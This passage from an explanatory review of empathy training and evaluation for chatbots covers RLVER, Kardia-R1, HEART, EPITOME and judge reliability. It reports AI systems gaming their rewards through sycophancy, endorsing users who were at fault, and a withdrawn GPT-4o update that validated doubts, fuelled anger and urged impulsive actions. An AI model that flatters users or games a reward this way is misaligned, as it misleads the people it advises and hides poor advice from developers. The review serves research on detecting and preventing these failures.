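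In the main tests, a good supporter never has to say something true that lowers the user's score. Some simulated users want critical analysis or self-reflection, so a frank reply can raise their score. The difficult case is a user who did something wrong but wants to hear that they didn't. The benchmark counts that conversation as a success if the user leaves happy, and it doesn't separately record who was at fault.

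"Genuine" could also refer to the model's motivation, but a model disposed to care about the user and one disposed to say whatever raises the score would both do well in these conversations.

### Replies to the charge of reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when a model finds a way to earn a high reward without doing what the designers wanted. Wang and colleagues give three main replies to this worry. The emotion score comes with written reasoning, so people can see why it rose or fell. The simulated users want different things, so no single trick should work on all of them. The best models also did not score higher just by writing more. With PPO, the reasoning model was briefer than its non-reasoning counterpart at first and became longer only after it had pulled ahead. With GRPO, the reasoning model was briefer for most of training.

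These arguments are partly convincing. Writing longer replies is a common way to game a language model's judgement, and length doesn't explain the gains here. But a model can also raise its score by agreeing with the user, and it can do that in a short reply as well as a long one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats sycophancy as a major form of reward hacking in its own right. The simulated user's written reasoning wouldn't reveal this as an error either. If a character wants to be told they did nothing wrong, "the reply supported me, so I feel better" is a sound explanation for a higher score.

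The model may also have learned responses that work mainly on one simulator. DeepSeek-V3 was the default simulated user in both training and testing, and it also labelled the strategies. The test scenarios had new characters and events but the same eight hidden intentions. A model could therefore learn which phrases DeepSeek-V3 tends to treat as comforting, and this would raise its empathy score on the benchmark.

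Zhang, Ma and colleagues offer evidence that SAGE's scores are meaningful outside the simulation. Across ten chatbots, the final emotion score correlated at 0.82 with ratings on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about how understood and accepted a person feels with a helper. It correlated at 0.79 with ratings of the conversations for qualities such as attentiveness. However, DeepSeek-V3 filled in the questionnaire, rather than a person in distress, by reading the simulated user's inner thoughts. The simulator had written those thoughts to explain the emotion score, so a high correlation mainly shows that the simulation is consistent with itself.

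Their other checks are better. When they repeated the test with GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini as the simulated user, the rankings of the ten chatbots stayed similar, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. Four people also judged whether the user's mood should go up or down at 100 points in the conversations, given the same information as the simulator. On average, they agreed with the simulator 85.3% of the time, more often than they agreed with one another (78.5%).

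This is decent evidence that SAGE can predict whether a described character's mood would improve or worsen. It doesn't show whether SAGE gets the size of the change right, or whether real users react as the character sheets imply. The agreement between simulators was also measured on chatbots that Zhang, Ma and colleagues had not trained on the score. Once a model has trained against DeepSeek-V3's reactions, its score from DeepSeek-V3 may rise faster than its scores from other judges.

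### Kardia-R1: grading the reply instead of the reaction

Kardia-R1, the system by Yuan and colleagues that writes out an analysis of the user before replying, takes its reward from a judge instead of a user's mood. The reward gives each of three components equal weight:

*r* = ⅓ *r*<sub>format</sub> + ⅓ *r*<sub>emotion</sub> + ⅓ *r*<sub>rubric</sub>

The format component checks that the analysis and the reply have all required parts. The emotion component is 1 if the model names the labelled emotion and 0 if it doesn't. The rubric component is the judge's score for relevance, clarity, empathy, fit with the expected style, and safety.

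This reward has some advantages over RLVER's. The emotion label gives the system at least one answer it can check. The judge also grades the reply on several criteria, so a reply can't earn full marks just by pleasing the user. The safety criterion, for instance, penalises harmful advice even if the user wants it.

However, the judge grades individual replies, so it doesn't track what happens to the user over the rest of the conversation. It also has to infer what the user needs, whereas SAGE's simulator has a hidden intention written into its instructions. A judge that misreads the user may reward a model for making the same mistake. Neither reward checks whether what the model tells the user is true.

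Yuan and colleagues also trained a version of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with a conventional reward model, which had learned from preferences between replies. This version scored 3.10 for empathy, compared with 3.74 for fine-tuning on examples alone and 3.79 for Kardia-R1. It named the right emotion in 45% of cases instead of 66%. Explicit criteria therefore avoided the damage that the learned reward did. Reinforcement learning most clearly improved how well replies matched the expected style, raising that score from 4.39 to 4.64. A GPT-5-mini judge gave these scores using a five-part rubric similar to the training criteria, so even the small gains partly measure success on those criteria.

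### Manipulative users

*Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested RLVER models on less cooperative simulated users, who gaslight the model, escalate a conflict or press for unconditional validation. It compared them with untrained Qwen models across 480 conversations. The PPO model with reasoning reached a final score of 0.963, against 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size. None of its conversations collapsed, and it detected hidden intentions 47% more often.

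The higher detection rate is the most direct sign so far that this training helps a model work out what someone wants. But S K and colleagues also devised a measure that separates following a user's emotions from improving them. On that measure, the trained model was not significantly better at showing that it knew how the user felt (p = 0.650), even though it had become better at raising the score. The researchers limit this finding to behaviour with this family of simulators, and don't claim to have tested the model's internal understanding or its fitness for clinical use.

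A high final score is also ambiguous when the user demands validation, because the model may have earned it either by kindly maintaining its position or by giving in. S K and colleagues designed their scoring to penalise formulaic replies, but a reply can be specific and attentive and still be far too agreeable.

### Users who want validation and the cost to everyone else

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested sycophancy more directly in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLVER's method and varied only the proportion of simulated users who privately wanted validation, from none to half. The proportion in RLVER's own mix is 24.6%, which matches the 123 training scenarios in which the user wants agreement or praise.

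They then gave the models 1,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had found the poster at fault in half of the posts. The researchers counted how often a model told the poster that they weren't in the wrong, without naming any fault. Two language models labelled the replies and agreed closely with human annotators on a sample of 150.

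The untrained model endorsed 34% of the posters who were at fault. Training without validation-seeking users left this rate almost unchanged, at 34% to 36%. The rate rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in the training mix. This is strong evidence that the choice of simulated users caused the change, since the rest of the method stayed the same.

Asking for honesty made little difference. When posters added that they wanted to be told directly if they were in the wrong, training still raised endorsement of those at fault by 11 points on average, compared with 13 without the request. This is probably the most worrying result for a real product, because users who suspect a chatbot is flattering them will naturally ask it to be frank.

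The models had not become worse at telling who was at fault. Zhang, Xie and colleagues showed this with signal-detection theory, which separates the ability to distinguish two groups from the readiness to say yes to either. Let *H* be the proportion of not-at-fault posters whom the model endorses, *F* the proportion of at-fault posters, and *z* the function that converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. Then

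*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A larger *d*′ means better discrimination, and a lower *c* means the model endorses more readily. The untrained model's rates of 61% and 34% give a *d*′ of about 0.69 and a *c* of about 0.07. If training raised them to 73% and 47%, *d*′ would still be about 0.69, but *c* would fall to −0.27. In the actual results, *c* fell steadily as the proportion of validation-seekers rose, while *d*′ stayed the same or rose slightly. The model could still distinguish the posters as well as before, but it was more willing to side with any of them.

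This probably happened because the model couldn't tell which users wanted validation. Users' goals were hard to infer from their opening messages, so it learned one way of responding to everyone. During training, its rate of endorsing users who wanted reflection or analysis rose from 71% to 92%, moving it further from what those users wanted.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues also ran a version in which the system prompt or the user stated the user's goal. The model then endorsed at least 96% of the people who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became more critical of the rest. Knowing people's goals helped it tailor its answers to please them, but its verdicts matched who was at fault no better than the untrained model's did. So even a model that understood the user's motivation perfectly would still have this problem if it were rewarded for the user's satisfaction.

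Changing the source of the reward helped only a little. The researchers replaced the mood score with a rating of the whole conversation by a language model that did not know the user's goal and was not told to value agreement. Raising the proportion of validation-seekers from zero to half still increased endorsement for at-fault posters who asked for honesty by 13 points, compared with 17 under the mood score. The rater could see the users' reactions, so it probably picked up their preference for agreement. Scores on a standard sycophancy test and on EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence, did not reveal this increase, as they showed no clear pattern when the proportion of validation-seekers rose.

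The published models show a similar tendency, but its cause is less certain. When posters who were at fault asked for honesty, five of the six usable models from this kind of research endorsed them more often than their base models did. The rise was only 3 to 6 points for RLVER's GRPO model without reasoning, depending on the judge, but Kardia-R1's endorsement rate went from 30% to 64% under one judge. Kardia-R1 learned from a rubric rather than from the mood of RLVER's users, so the mix of validation-seekers among those users can't explain its rise. Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's example conversations produced most of its other changes and may have caused this one too, but nobody has run the comparison that would settle it.

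Given these findings, developers could report the mix of simulated users, as they report other training settings, and add simulated users who reward the model for challenging them. Zhang, Xie and colleagues also tried penalising endorsement directly, but the results varied so much between training runs that they don't recommend it.

All of this evidence comes from simulated users and written posts, and Zhang, Xie and colleagues leave open whether real users' reactions would have the same effect. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) offers a hint in its description of RLUF, a related 2025 system that trained a reward model to predict positive reactions from users of a live product. RLUF's developers reported more positive reactions after deployment, but also pressure towards reward hacking, which they had to balance against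 helpfulness and safety.

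## HEART: testing emotional support when the person pushes back

Most blind comparisons of chatbots and people use one question and one answer, while RLVER's longer conversations involve only simulated users. *HEART* (2026) falls between these approaches. It stopped emotional-support conversations at a difficult moment and had both people and language models write the supporter's next message. Judges then chose between pairs of messages without knowing who had written them. In a few of the conversations, the person seeking help is angry or rejects what the supporter offers, so stock sympathetic phrases probably won't help much.

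### One message at a difficult moment

The benchmark has 300 dialogue histories, 280 of them from ESConv, a dataset in which crowd workers discussed their problems with briefly trained supporters. Automated filters selected points where the support seeker shows distress or conflict, or asks directly for help, and where several kinds of reply could work. For the other 20 histories, a language model rewrote the support seeker's messages to make them hostile.

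Each history has three replies from a group of twelve people, including some clinicians, and one from each of 16 models. Every reply had to be one to three sentences long, so length should matter much less than in the Reddit comparison of ChatGPT with physicians. But the models' system prompt included an instruction to acknowledge feelings, while the people's instructions stressed natural, speech-like language and respect for boundaries.

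Human raters picked the reply that best continued the conversation in a natural and empathic way, without any scoring guide. Language models also judged the pairs, using a rubric with five dimensions:

- Human alignment: whether the reply sounds like something a thoughtful person might say.
- Empathic responsiveness: whether it acknowledges the seeker's feelings and avoids judging or minimising them.
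- Attunement: whether it picks up the details and emotional signals of this particular conversation.
- Resonance: whether it moves the conversation forward, for example with a relevant question or a concrete next step.
- Task-following: whether it stays within safe limits and addresses the seeker's explicit or implicit goals.

Attunement, resonance and task-following all concern the user's underlying motivation, but the judges had no record of what each seeker wanted. They had to infer it from the same messages the models had read, whereas RLVER's simulator works from a written hidden intention. In one of the rubric's high-scoring examples of attunement, the reply tells someone stuck at home while their friends move on, "You're not lazy; you're exhausted and discouraged." The reply uses details from the conversation, but it also states a guess as a fact, and a judge following this example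 would reward the guess whether or not it was right.

HEART also tests only one reply. The conversation history has several turns, but the seeker never answers the new message, so the test can't show whether a supporter would notice a mistake and recover from it.

### From paired choices to ratings

The researchers turned the judges' choices into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entrant *i* a strength θ*ᵢ* and sets the probability that *i* beats *j* at

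*P*(*i* beats *j*) = *e*^θ*ᵢ* / (*e*^θ*ᵢ* + *e*^θ*ⱼ*)

They then converted the strengths into a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess:

Elo*ᵢ* = 400 × (θ*ᵢ* − average θ) / ln 10 + 1500

Suppose there are only two entrants, A and B, and judges prefer A in 60 of their 100 meetings. The odds in A's favour are 60 to 40, so the difference in strength is ln 1.5, or 0.405. The difference in rating is 400 × 0.405 / 2.303, or about 70 points, which puts A at 1535 and B at 1465. With more entrants, the calculation finds the strengths that best fit all the results. HEART also gives a choice more weight if the judge strongly preferred the winner.

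The leaderboard includes the following entrants. The last three columns are percentiles.

| Entrant | Rating | Human alignment | Empathic responsiveness | Attunement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1611.8 | 62.9 | 68.9 | 91.3 |
| Polaris 4.0 | 1604.0 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 77.2 |
| GPT-o3 | 1587.5 | 64.7 | 69.2 | 83.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1561.8 | 69.9 | 68.3 | 66.4 |
| Best human | 1510.0 | 52.6 | 50.7 | 51.2 |
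| GPT-4o | 1495.9 | 40.9 | 41.1 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1471.0 | 50.1 | 50.9 | 42.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1384.6 | 21.2 | 18.1 | 11.8 |
| Original ESConv replies | 1343.1 | 9.5 | 10.3 | 22.5 |

Eight models rated above the human entry and eight below it. The leaderboard labels this entry "Best Human", but the methods section labels it "Average Human" and defines it as the highest-scoring human reply to each history. If that definition is right, a typical human supporter would rate lower. GPT-5's lead of 102 points over the human entry implies that judges would prefer its reply about 64% of the time.

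The order of the entrants is probably more reliable than the gaps between them. GPT-5's rating implies it should beat an average opponent about 66% of the time, but the leaderboard lists its win rate as 85.9%. The win rate comes from the language-model judges and ignores how strongly they preferred the winner, which may explain part of the mismatch. *HEART* is also unclear about how much the ratings depend on human choices.

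In comparisons between a model and a person, human raters chose the model's reply in 46.8% of cases and the person's in 35.8%. The remaining 17.4% were ties, although the method as described doesn't allow them. Without the ties, models won about 57% of the time. This average includes some weak models, but the advantage is still much smaller than in the Reddit comparison, where evaluators preferred ChatGPT in 78.6% of cases. Some of the difference may be because the replies in HEART were similar in length, and because its human writers were trying to be supportive, while those on Reddit were answering medical questions in their spare time.

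The original ESConv replies came last, below every model. Developers who fine-tune on ESConv are therefore training models to imitate messages that judges like less than the output of a fairly old Llama model with a short instruction. The comparison is a little unfair to the original supporters, who were typing in a live chat and didn't know anyone would later judge one message on its own. They also did better on attunement than on human alignment, where their messages scored only 9.5 even though people wrote them. Human alignment therefore seems to measure polish more than resemblance to how people write.

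### Polaris and the authors' employer

Hippocratic AI, a healthcare company that employs some of the researchers behind *HEART*, makes Polaris 4.0, which came second overall and first on three of the five dimensions. The paper discusses Polaris at some length, pointing out that it starts responding in about 0.4 seconds and that no other model tested was both that fast and rated above the human entry. The researchers say this makes it suitable for voice calls with patients.

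Hiding the writers' names from the raters protects against favouritism, and nothing in the results suggests manipulation. But people with a commercial interest in one entrant helped choose the dimensions, conversations and instructions, so an independent repeat would be more valuable than usual. HEART recommends against using its scores in marketing without clearly documenting how the evaluation worked.

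All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier. By October 2026 their makers had released newer ones, so the leaderboard is a poor guide to which current model gives the best support. The finding that general ability isn't enough for good support may hold for longer. HEART ratings correlated at 0.70 with an index of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, but GPT-o3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which had the same score on that index, finished more than 115 points apart on HEART.

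### What people did better

*HEART* reports that people were better at reframing a problem, naming tension in the conversation and changing their tone to suit the moment. Naming tension means saying openly that something has gone wrong between the speakers. In the invented example of the message to a sister, the user might snap that they asked for a draft, not therapy. A supporter could answer, "I kept asking questions when you wanted help writing. Here's a sharper version." Saying "I hear how much pain you're in" again would give the user more of what they had just objected to.

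The researchers compared styles by having a language model label each reply with any of 15 support strategies, such as reflecting what the seeker said, normalising an experience or offering a different perspective. On a sample of 300 replies, the labels matched human annotators' labels fairly well. People used the strategies more evenly than the models did. The gap between their most and least common strategies was 60 percentage points, compared with 71 for the Llama models and about 80 for the GPT and Claude families. The models relied mostly on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement.

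Some of this difference may come from the set-up, since the system prompt told the models to acknowledge feelings and they did so constantly. Twelve people with different habits will also produce more variety as a group than a few related models. Having a range of strategies is useful only if the supporter picks the right one for the person, and the usage figures don't measure that.

The evidence for naming tension is weaker. None of the 15 strategies covers naming tension or setting boundaries, so the claim rests on the researchers' reading of the replies. They also acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't yet measure "empathic containment", their term for staying engaged with strong emotion while setting limits.

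### Twenty hostile conversations

The hostile histories follow four patterns: the seeker is hostile from the beginning, grows steadily angrier, lashes out suddenly in the middle or becomes angry late on. Each history ends with a highly hostile message that the supporter must answer. The researchers rewrote only the seeker's messages, so the supporter's earlier replies were written to a calmer person. Whoever takes over may have to make up for several replies that seem oblivious to the seeker's anger. This is a reasonable but slightly artificial test of whether a supporter can repair the conversation.

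When the seeker was hostile, human supporters more often set boundaries or acknowledged the seeker's frustration and mistrust, while models tended to repeat the reassurance and problem-solving that had worked elsewhere. HEART reports that the leading models beat the human baseline in ordinary dialogues but only matched it in hostile ones. It also reports that overall ratings were similar in both kinds of dialogue, and the leaderboard doesn't list the separate ratings needed to resolve this discrepancy.

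Twenty dialogues are too few to settle the question anyway. If a model's replies won exactly half, the 95% confidence interval for its true win rate would run from about 28% to 72%. With 280 dialogues, it would run from 44% to 56%. Using several raters can make the verdict on each dialogue more reliable, but it doesn't add new situations. HEART calculates uncertainty from the number of comparisons, which treats repeated judgements of the same dialogue as independent evidence.

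HEART describes this part of the study as exploratory, which is fair. The observation that models keep reassuring people who reject reassurance fits the strategy results and seems quite likely to hold up. The claim that people and models perform equally well under hostility needs a much larger test, preferably with seekers who can reply.

### EPITOME's three mechanisms

Researchers also score empathy in several other ways, which measure noticeably different things. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPITOME, which scores a reply from 0 to 2 on each of three mechanisms. The paper illustrates the scoring with replies to someone who writes that they are about to have an anxiety attack.

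| Mechanism | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions: expressing warmth or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations: conveying an understanding of the person's experience | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations: asking about what the person hasn't said | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

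Eight trained crowd workers labelled 10,143 pairs of posts and replies from Reddit and TalkLife, a peer-support network. Sharma and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict the labels and ran it on 235,000 exchanges. Replies with more empathy tended to get more positive feedback from the people seeking support, which is some evidence that the scale measures something people value.

EPITOME separates cognitive empathy from warmth better than a single rating does. However, it measures expressed empathy, because the researchers considered it difficult and ethically risky to ask distressed people for ratings. A reply counts as a strong interpretation if it names the feeling or experience the supporter has inferred, or describes a similar experience. The person seeking support never confirms that the inference is right. A reply that only gives advice scores zero on every scale, however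 useful the advice is.

Automated scoring is also a problem because models trained to score EPITOME replies tend to ignore the seeker's post, according to a finding by Lee and colleagues (2023) cited in *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025). Such a model can detect empathetic phrases but not whether they suit the person.

### EmoBench, EQ-Bench and SENSE-7

Other tests consist of questions about emotions. *EmoBench* (2024) has 400 hand-written questions in English and Chinese on understanding emotions and applying that understanding. The original *EQ-Bench* (2023) has 60 questions in English on emotional understanding. Such tests measure cognitive empathy more directly than HEART does because they don't depend on how kind a reply sounds. But a model can answer the questions correctly and still write a poor message to an upset person. *EQ-Bench* scores also correlated strongly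 with scores on general benchmarks, so the test may add little to what developers already know about a model's ability.

EQ-Bench 3 replaced the questions with conversations, which *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) describes as role-plays about situations such as relationship conflicts and workplace mediation. One version of its leaderboard used Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the judge and rated models on traits such as warmth, assertiveness, compliance and moralising. EQ-Bench 3 covers pushback over several turns better than HEART's single replies do, but it has no human entrants and relies on a language model as judge. It also failed to reveal the sycophancy that RLVER's method can produce.

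SENSE-7 takes its ratings from the user. Suh, Le and colleagues (2025), in *SENSE-7*, had 109 employees of a large technology company use chatbots for help that they actually needed, at work or in their personal lives. After each of 695 conversations, the participants rated every reply from the chatbot on seven dimensions:

- understanding their feelings
- understanding their perspective, including goals and intentions
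- responding appropriately, including knowing when to advise
- expressing a wish to help
- showing interest
- taking their circumstances into account
- remembering earlier exchanges

Of these measures, SENSE-7 comes closest to measuring whether the system understood why the person was writing, because that person does the rating. Participants particularly valued being understood and getting replies tailored to them. A single poor reply considerably lowered their rating of a whole conversation, an effect that a benchmark testing one message at a time can't detect.

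The study is limited by its chatbots, which used the now old GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and by its participants, who were mostly technology workers choosing what to discuss in a company study. Users can also be wrong about whether they were understood, particularly if a chatbot flatters them. Still, their ratings give researchers something to compare with outsiders' judgements.

### How far to trust the judges

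Developers like language-model judges because human raters are slow and expensive. Across 1,125 of HEART's comparisons, the judges agreed with people 78.7% of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with one another (79.5%). Only the judges had the rubric, so the close match is not simply the result of shared instructions.

Agreement between judges and people fell to 61.3% in ambiguous cases, where the human raters had no clear consensus. Guessing would give about 50%. Some of the fall was inevitable because there was little consensus to match, and *HEART* doesn't report how often people agreed with each other in these cases. More worryingly, when the judges disagreed with people, they were more likely to favour warm but generic replies, such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way." A developer who used these judges as a reward would risk training a model to write such replies when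 it is hardest to work out what the person needs.

Adding judges from other companies may not help much. The GPT, Claude and Gemini judges agreed with one another in 85.9% of comparisons, more often than they agreed with people, which suggests they share some preferences. The researchers report that when judges and people chose the same winner, their reasons overlapped in 68% of cases. That figure counts themes that neither mentioned as well as themes that both mentioned, so it may overstate how similar their reasons were.

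In the Northwestern University study *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts, many crowd workers and three language models rate 200 text conversations. The conversations came from four datasets, including EmpatheticDialogues and EPITOME, each with its own rating questions, 21 in all. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to Northwestern's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026).

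The preprint measures agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and penalises large differences more than small ones. The median across the questions was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd (although the discussion section gives 0.20 for the crowd). The comparison slightly favours Gemini because Kumar and colleagues compared it with the median of the three experts' ratings, which smooths out individual quirks, but compared the experts with each other in pairs.

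Crowd workers were also more generous than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, a supporter responded to a personal disclosure by saying that everyone wishes things were different. The experts considered this dismissive. One crowd worker agreed, but another counted it as validating emotions and a third as demonstrating understanding. HEART's raters likewise received no rubric, and many studies that find AI more empathetic than people have relied on similar raters.

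The experts agreed most about things visible in the text, such as whether the supporter asked a question or gave advice. Their median kappa was 0.76 for EPITOME's explorations, but only 0.29 for its interpretations and 0.43 for a similar question about demonstrating understanding. Kumar and colleagues explain that judging people's intentions and emotional states involves guesswork, because a transcript doesn't show them. Experts given more training might do better, but for now the questions closest to whether the supporter understood the person are among the least reliably answered.

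Gemini's performance was uneven too. Its agreement with the experts on whether a supporter had dismissed someone's emotions was only 0.17, compared with 0.35 to 0.51 among the experts. That's a serious weakness in a judge meant to catch harmful replies.

Judges can also differ widely in how they use a scale. Ha and colleagues had the EPITOME classifier and GPT-5-mini score the same replies from an ordinary Llama model, using the same definitions. For interpretations, the classifier's average was 0.46 out of 2 and GPT-5-mini's was 1.88. For explorations, the averages were 0.15 and 1.15. An EPITOME score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which judge produced it, and comparing scores from papers that used different judges is even less informative.

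Matthew Groh, one of the Northwestern researchers, warns in the university's article about over-validation, such as telling someone they did everything right to avoid a hard truth. He thinks models still need to learn "appropriate confrontation" from human experts. But none of the study's 21 questions covers whether a reply is true or whether it endorses a harmful belief, so even a judge that answered all of them exactly as an expert would could give an over-validating reply excellent marks.

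Expert ratings also don't necessarily match those of the person seeking support. In one of the Northwestern datasets, the support-seekers rated the replies themselves. On six of its nine questions, the crowd's ratings matched theirs better than the experts' did, with median kappas of 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. Kumar and colleagues suggest that seekers and crowd workers may both inflate their ratings out of politeness, which would make the ratings similar without any shared insight. That may well be part of the explanation, but both kappas are low, so neither group was a good substitute for asking the seeker.

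Suh and colleagues ran a similar check with a language model. They gave GPT-4o the transcripts of 672 conversations and definitions of the seven dimensions, and had it predict how the users had rated the chatbot's empathy on a five-level scale. It was right 48.7% of the time. Answering "very good" every time would have been right 46.7% of the time, because users were so often satisfied. GPT-4o's predictions correlated somewhat with the users' ratings (a rank correlation of 0.369). Participants' comments showed that they had judged the replies partly against expectations they had never typed into the chat.

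## The GPT-4o update and experiments on affirming advice

If outside judges often misread what a user wanted, a developer could ask the user instead. In April 2025, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to help train an update to GPT-4o, one of the chatbot's models. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how sycophantic replies affect people who ask for advice about a quarrel.

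### A new reward among several

OpenAI published a short notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in the days after the withdrawal, and a more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The update was meant to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and work better across a variety of tasks. It combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback from users, memory and fresher data. Neither account mentions a goal of making the model more empathetic.

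In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, which cover questions such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. In the simplest arrangement, the total reward for a reply *y* to a message *x* would be a weighted sum:

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *w*₁*r*₁(*x*, *y*) + *w*₂*r*₂(*x*, *y*) + …

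The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A new signal can change what a model learns even if all the old ones stay in place. Suppose a user writes that they want to resign tonight after a humiliating meeting. Reply A sympathises and suggests waiting until morning, while reply B tells them to go for it. OpenAI hasn't said what weights it used, so the numbers here are invented. On the main reward signal, A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.6, so training on that signal alone favours A. On the thumbs signal, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.6 and the thumbs signal a weight of 0.4, A's combined score is 0.68 and B's is 0.72, so training favours B.

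The updated model did more than flatter people. OpenAI writes that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

### Why the checks before release missed it

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat, asked experienced staff to talk to the model, carried out safety evaluations, and gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and none of the launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but hadn't yet made that work part of the launch process.

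The automated results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the favourable results over these impressions, which it now calls the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between replies, and how much people use the model. A model that has learned to please users should do well on all three, whether or not its advice is good.

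The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew that something had gone wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's personality or behaviour as possible reasons to block a launch, and to include sycophancy tests in its launch process.

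### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI could directly observe the dates, the contents of the update and the results of its own tests, so there's little reason to doubt its account of them. Its explanation of the cause is much less certain. Its "early assessment" is that each change looked beneficial individually but that the changes may have contributed to sycophancy when combined. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift. It also says that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

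Training the same update without the thumbs signal would show whether the sycophancy goes away, but neither account reports such a test. The two accounts also seem slightly inconsistent. The first describes thumbs feedback as a regular part of how OpenAI teaches its models, while the second says this update introduced a reward signal based on it. OpenAI may have previously used the ratings in some other way, but it doesn't explain.

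The episode therefore isn't evidence that empathy training makes models sycophantic, and it's only suggestive evidence about the thumbs signal in particular. It does show that a model can win real users' immediate approval while behaving in ways its developer considers harmful enough to withdraw the update. Zhang, Xie and colleagues had much better control over the cause in their experiments with RLVER's method, but they used simulated users rather than real ones. Their findings agree with the OpenAI case.

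OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which a thumbs-up given right after reading a response can't measure. That seems like the right aim, but it is harder to reward, because many other events affect how somebody feels a month after a conversation.

### Social sycophancy in eleven models

Most earlier tests of sycophancy measured whether a model agrees with a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng and colleagues study "social sycophancy", which they define as affirming the user personally, including their actions, perspective and self-image. A model can be socially sycophantic while contradicting the user, as when somebody writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you".

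The researchers tested eleven models, four from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and seven from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. The models included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, so the results describe an older generation of assistants. The test messages came in three sets. The first contained general requests for advice. The second came from "Am I the Asshole?", the Reddit forum that Zhang, Xie and colleagues also used, and included only posts where readers had agreed that the poster was in the wrong. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* gives the example of someone who asked whether they were wrong to leave their rubbish in a park that had no bins. The third set described potentially harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

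A language model sorted the replies, and the researchers calculated an endorsement rate:

endorsement rate = replies that explicitly affirm the action / replies that explicitly affirm or explicitly don't affirm it

| Messages | Number | Human endorsement | Average model endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Forum posts where readers blamed the poster | 2,000 | 0%, because of how the researchers chose the posts | 51% |
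| Potentially harmful actions | 6,560 | not given | 47% |

The headline result is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Scientific American and The Decoder both repeated this figure as a relative increase, but it is almost certainly a difference in percentage points. For general advice, Cheng and colleagues label the results with their difference from the human rate of 39%, and these differences average 48 points. Averaging that with the other two differences, 51 and 47, gives 48.7, which rounds to 49. A relative increase of 49% on the human rate would give only 58%, so the usual wording understates the gap. A relative increase can't be calculated at all for the forum posts, where the human rate was zero.

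However, the rate excludes replies that took no explicit side, and there seem to have been many of them. For harmful actions, the median model had 1,432 replies that counted, out of 6,560 messages. If that model endorsed the action in 47% of those replies, it explicitly approved of about 670 actions, or roughly one in ten of the whole set. This is still too many, especially for forged signatures, but far fewer than half.

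### Three experiments on apologising

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to find out how affirmation affects people. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that the researchers had committed to their analysis in advance.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts, adapted from forum posts where readers had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. They read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the forum readers that they were at fault, then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. In the first experiment, the reply was also either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. The second experiment used the neutral replies and told some participants that a person had written them.

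In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. In half of the conditions, the chatbot affirmed users about as often as leading commercial models did, and in the other half it disapproved of their actions.

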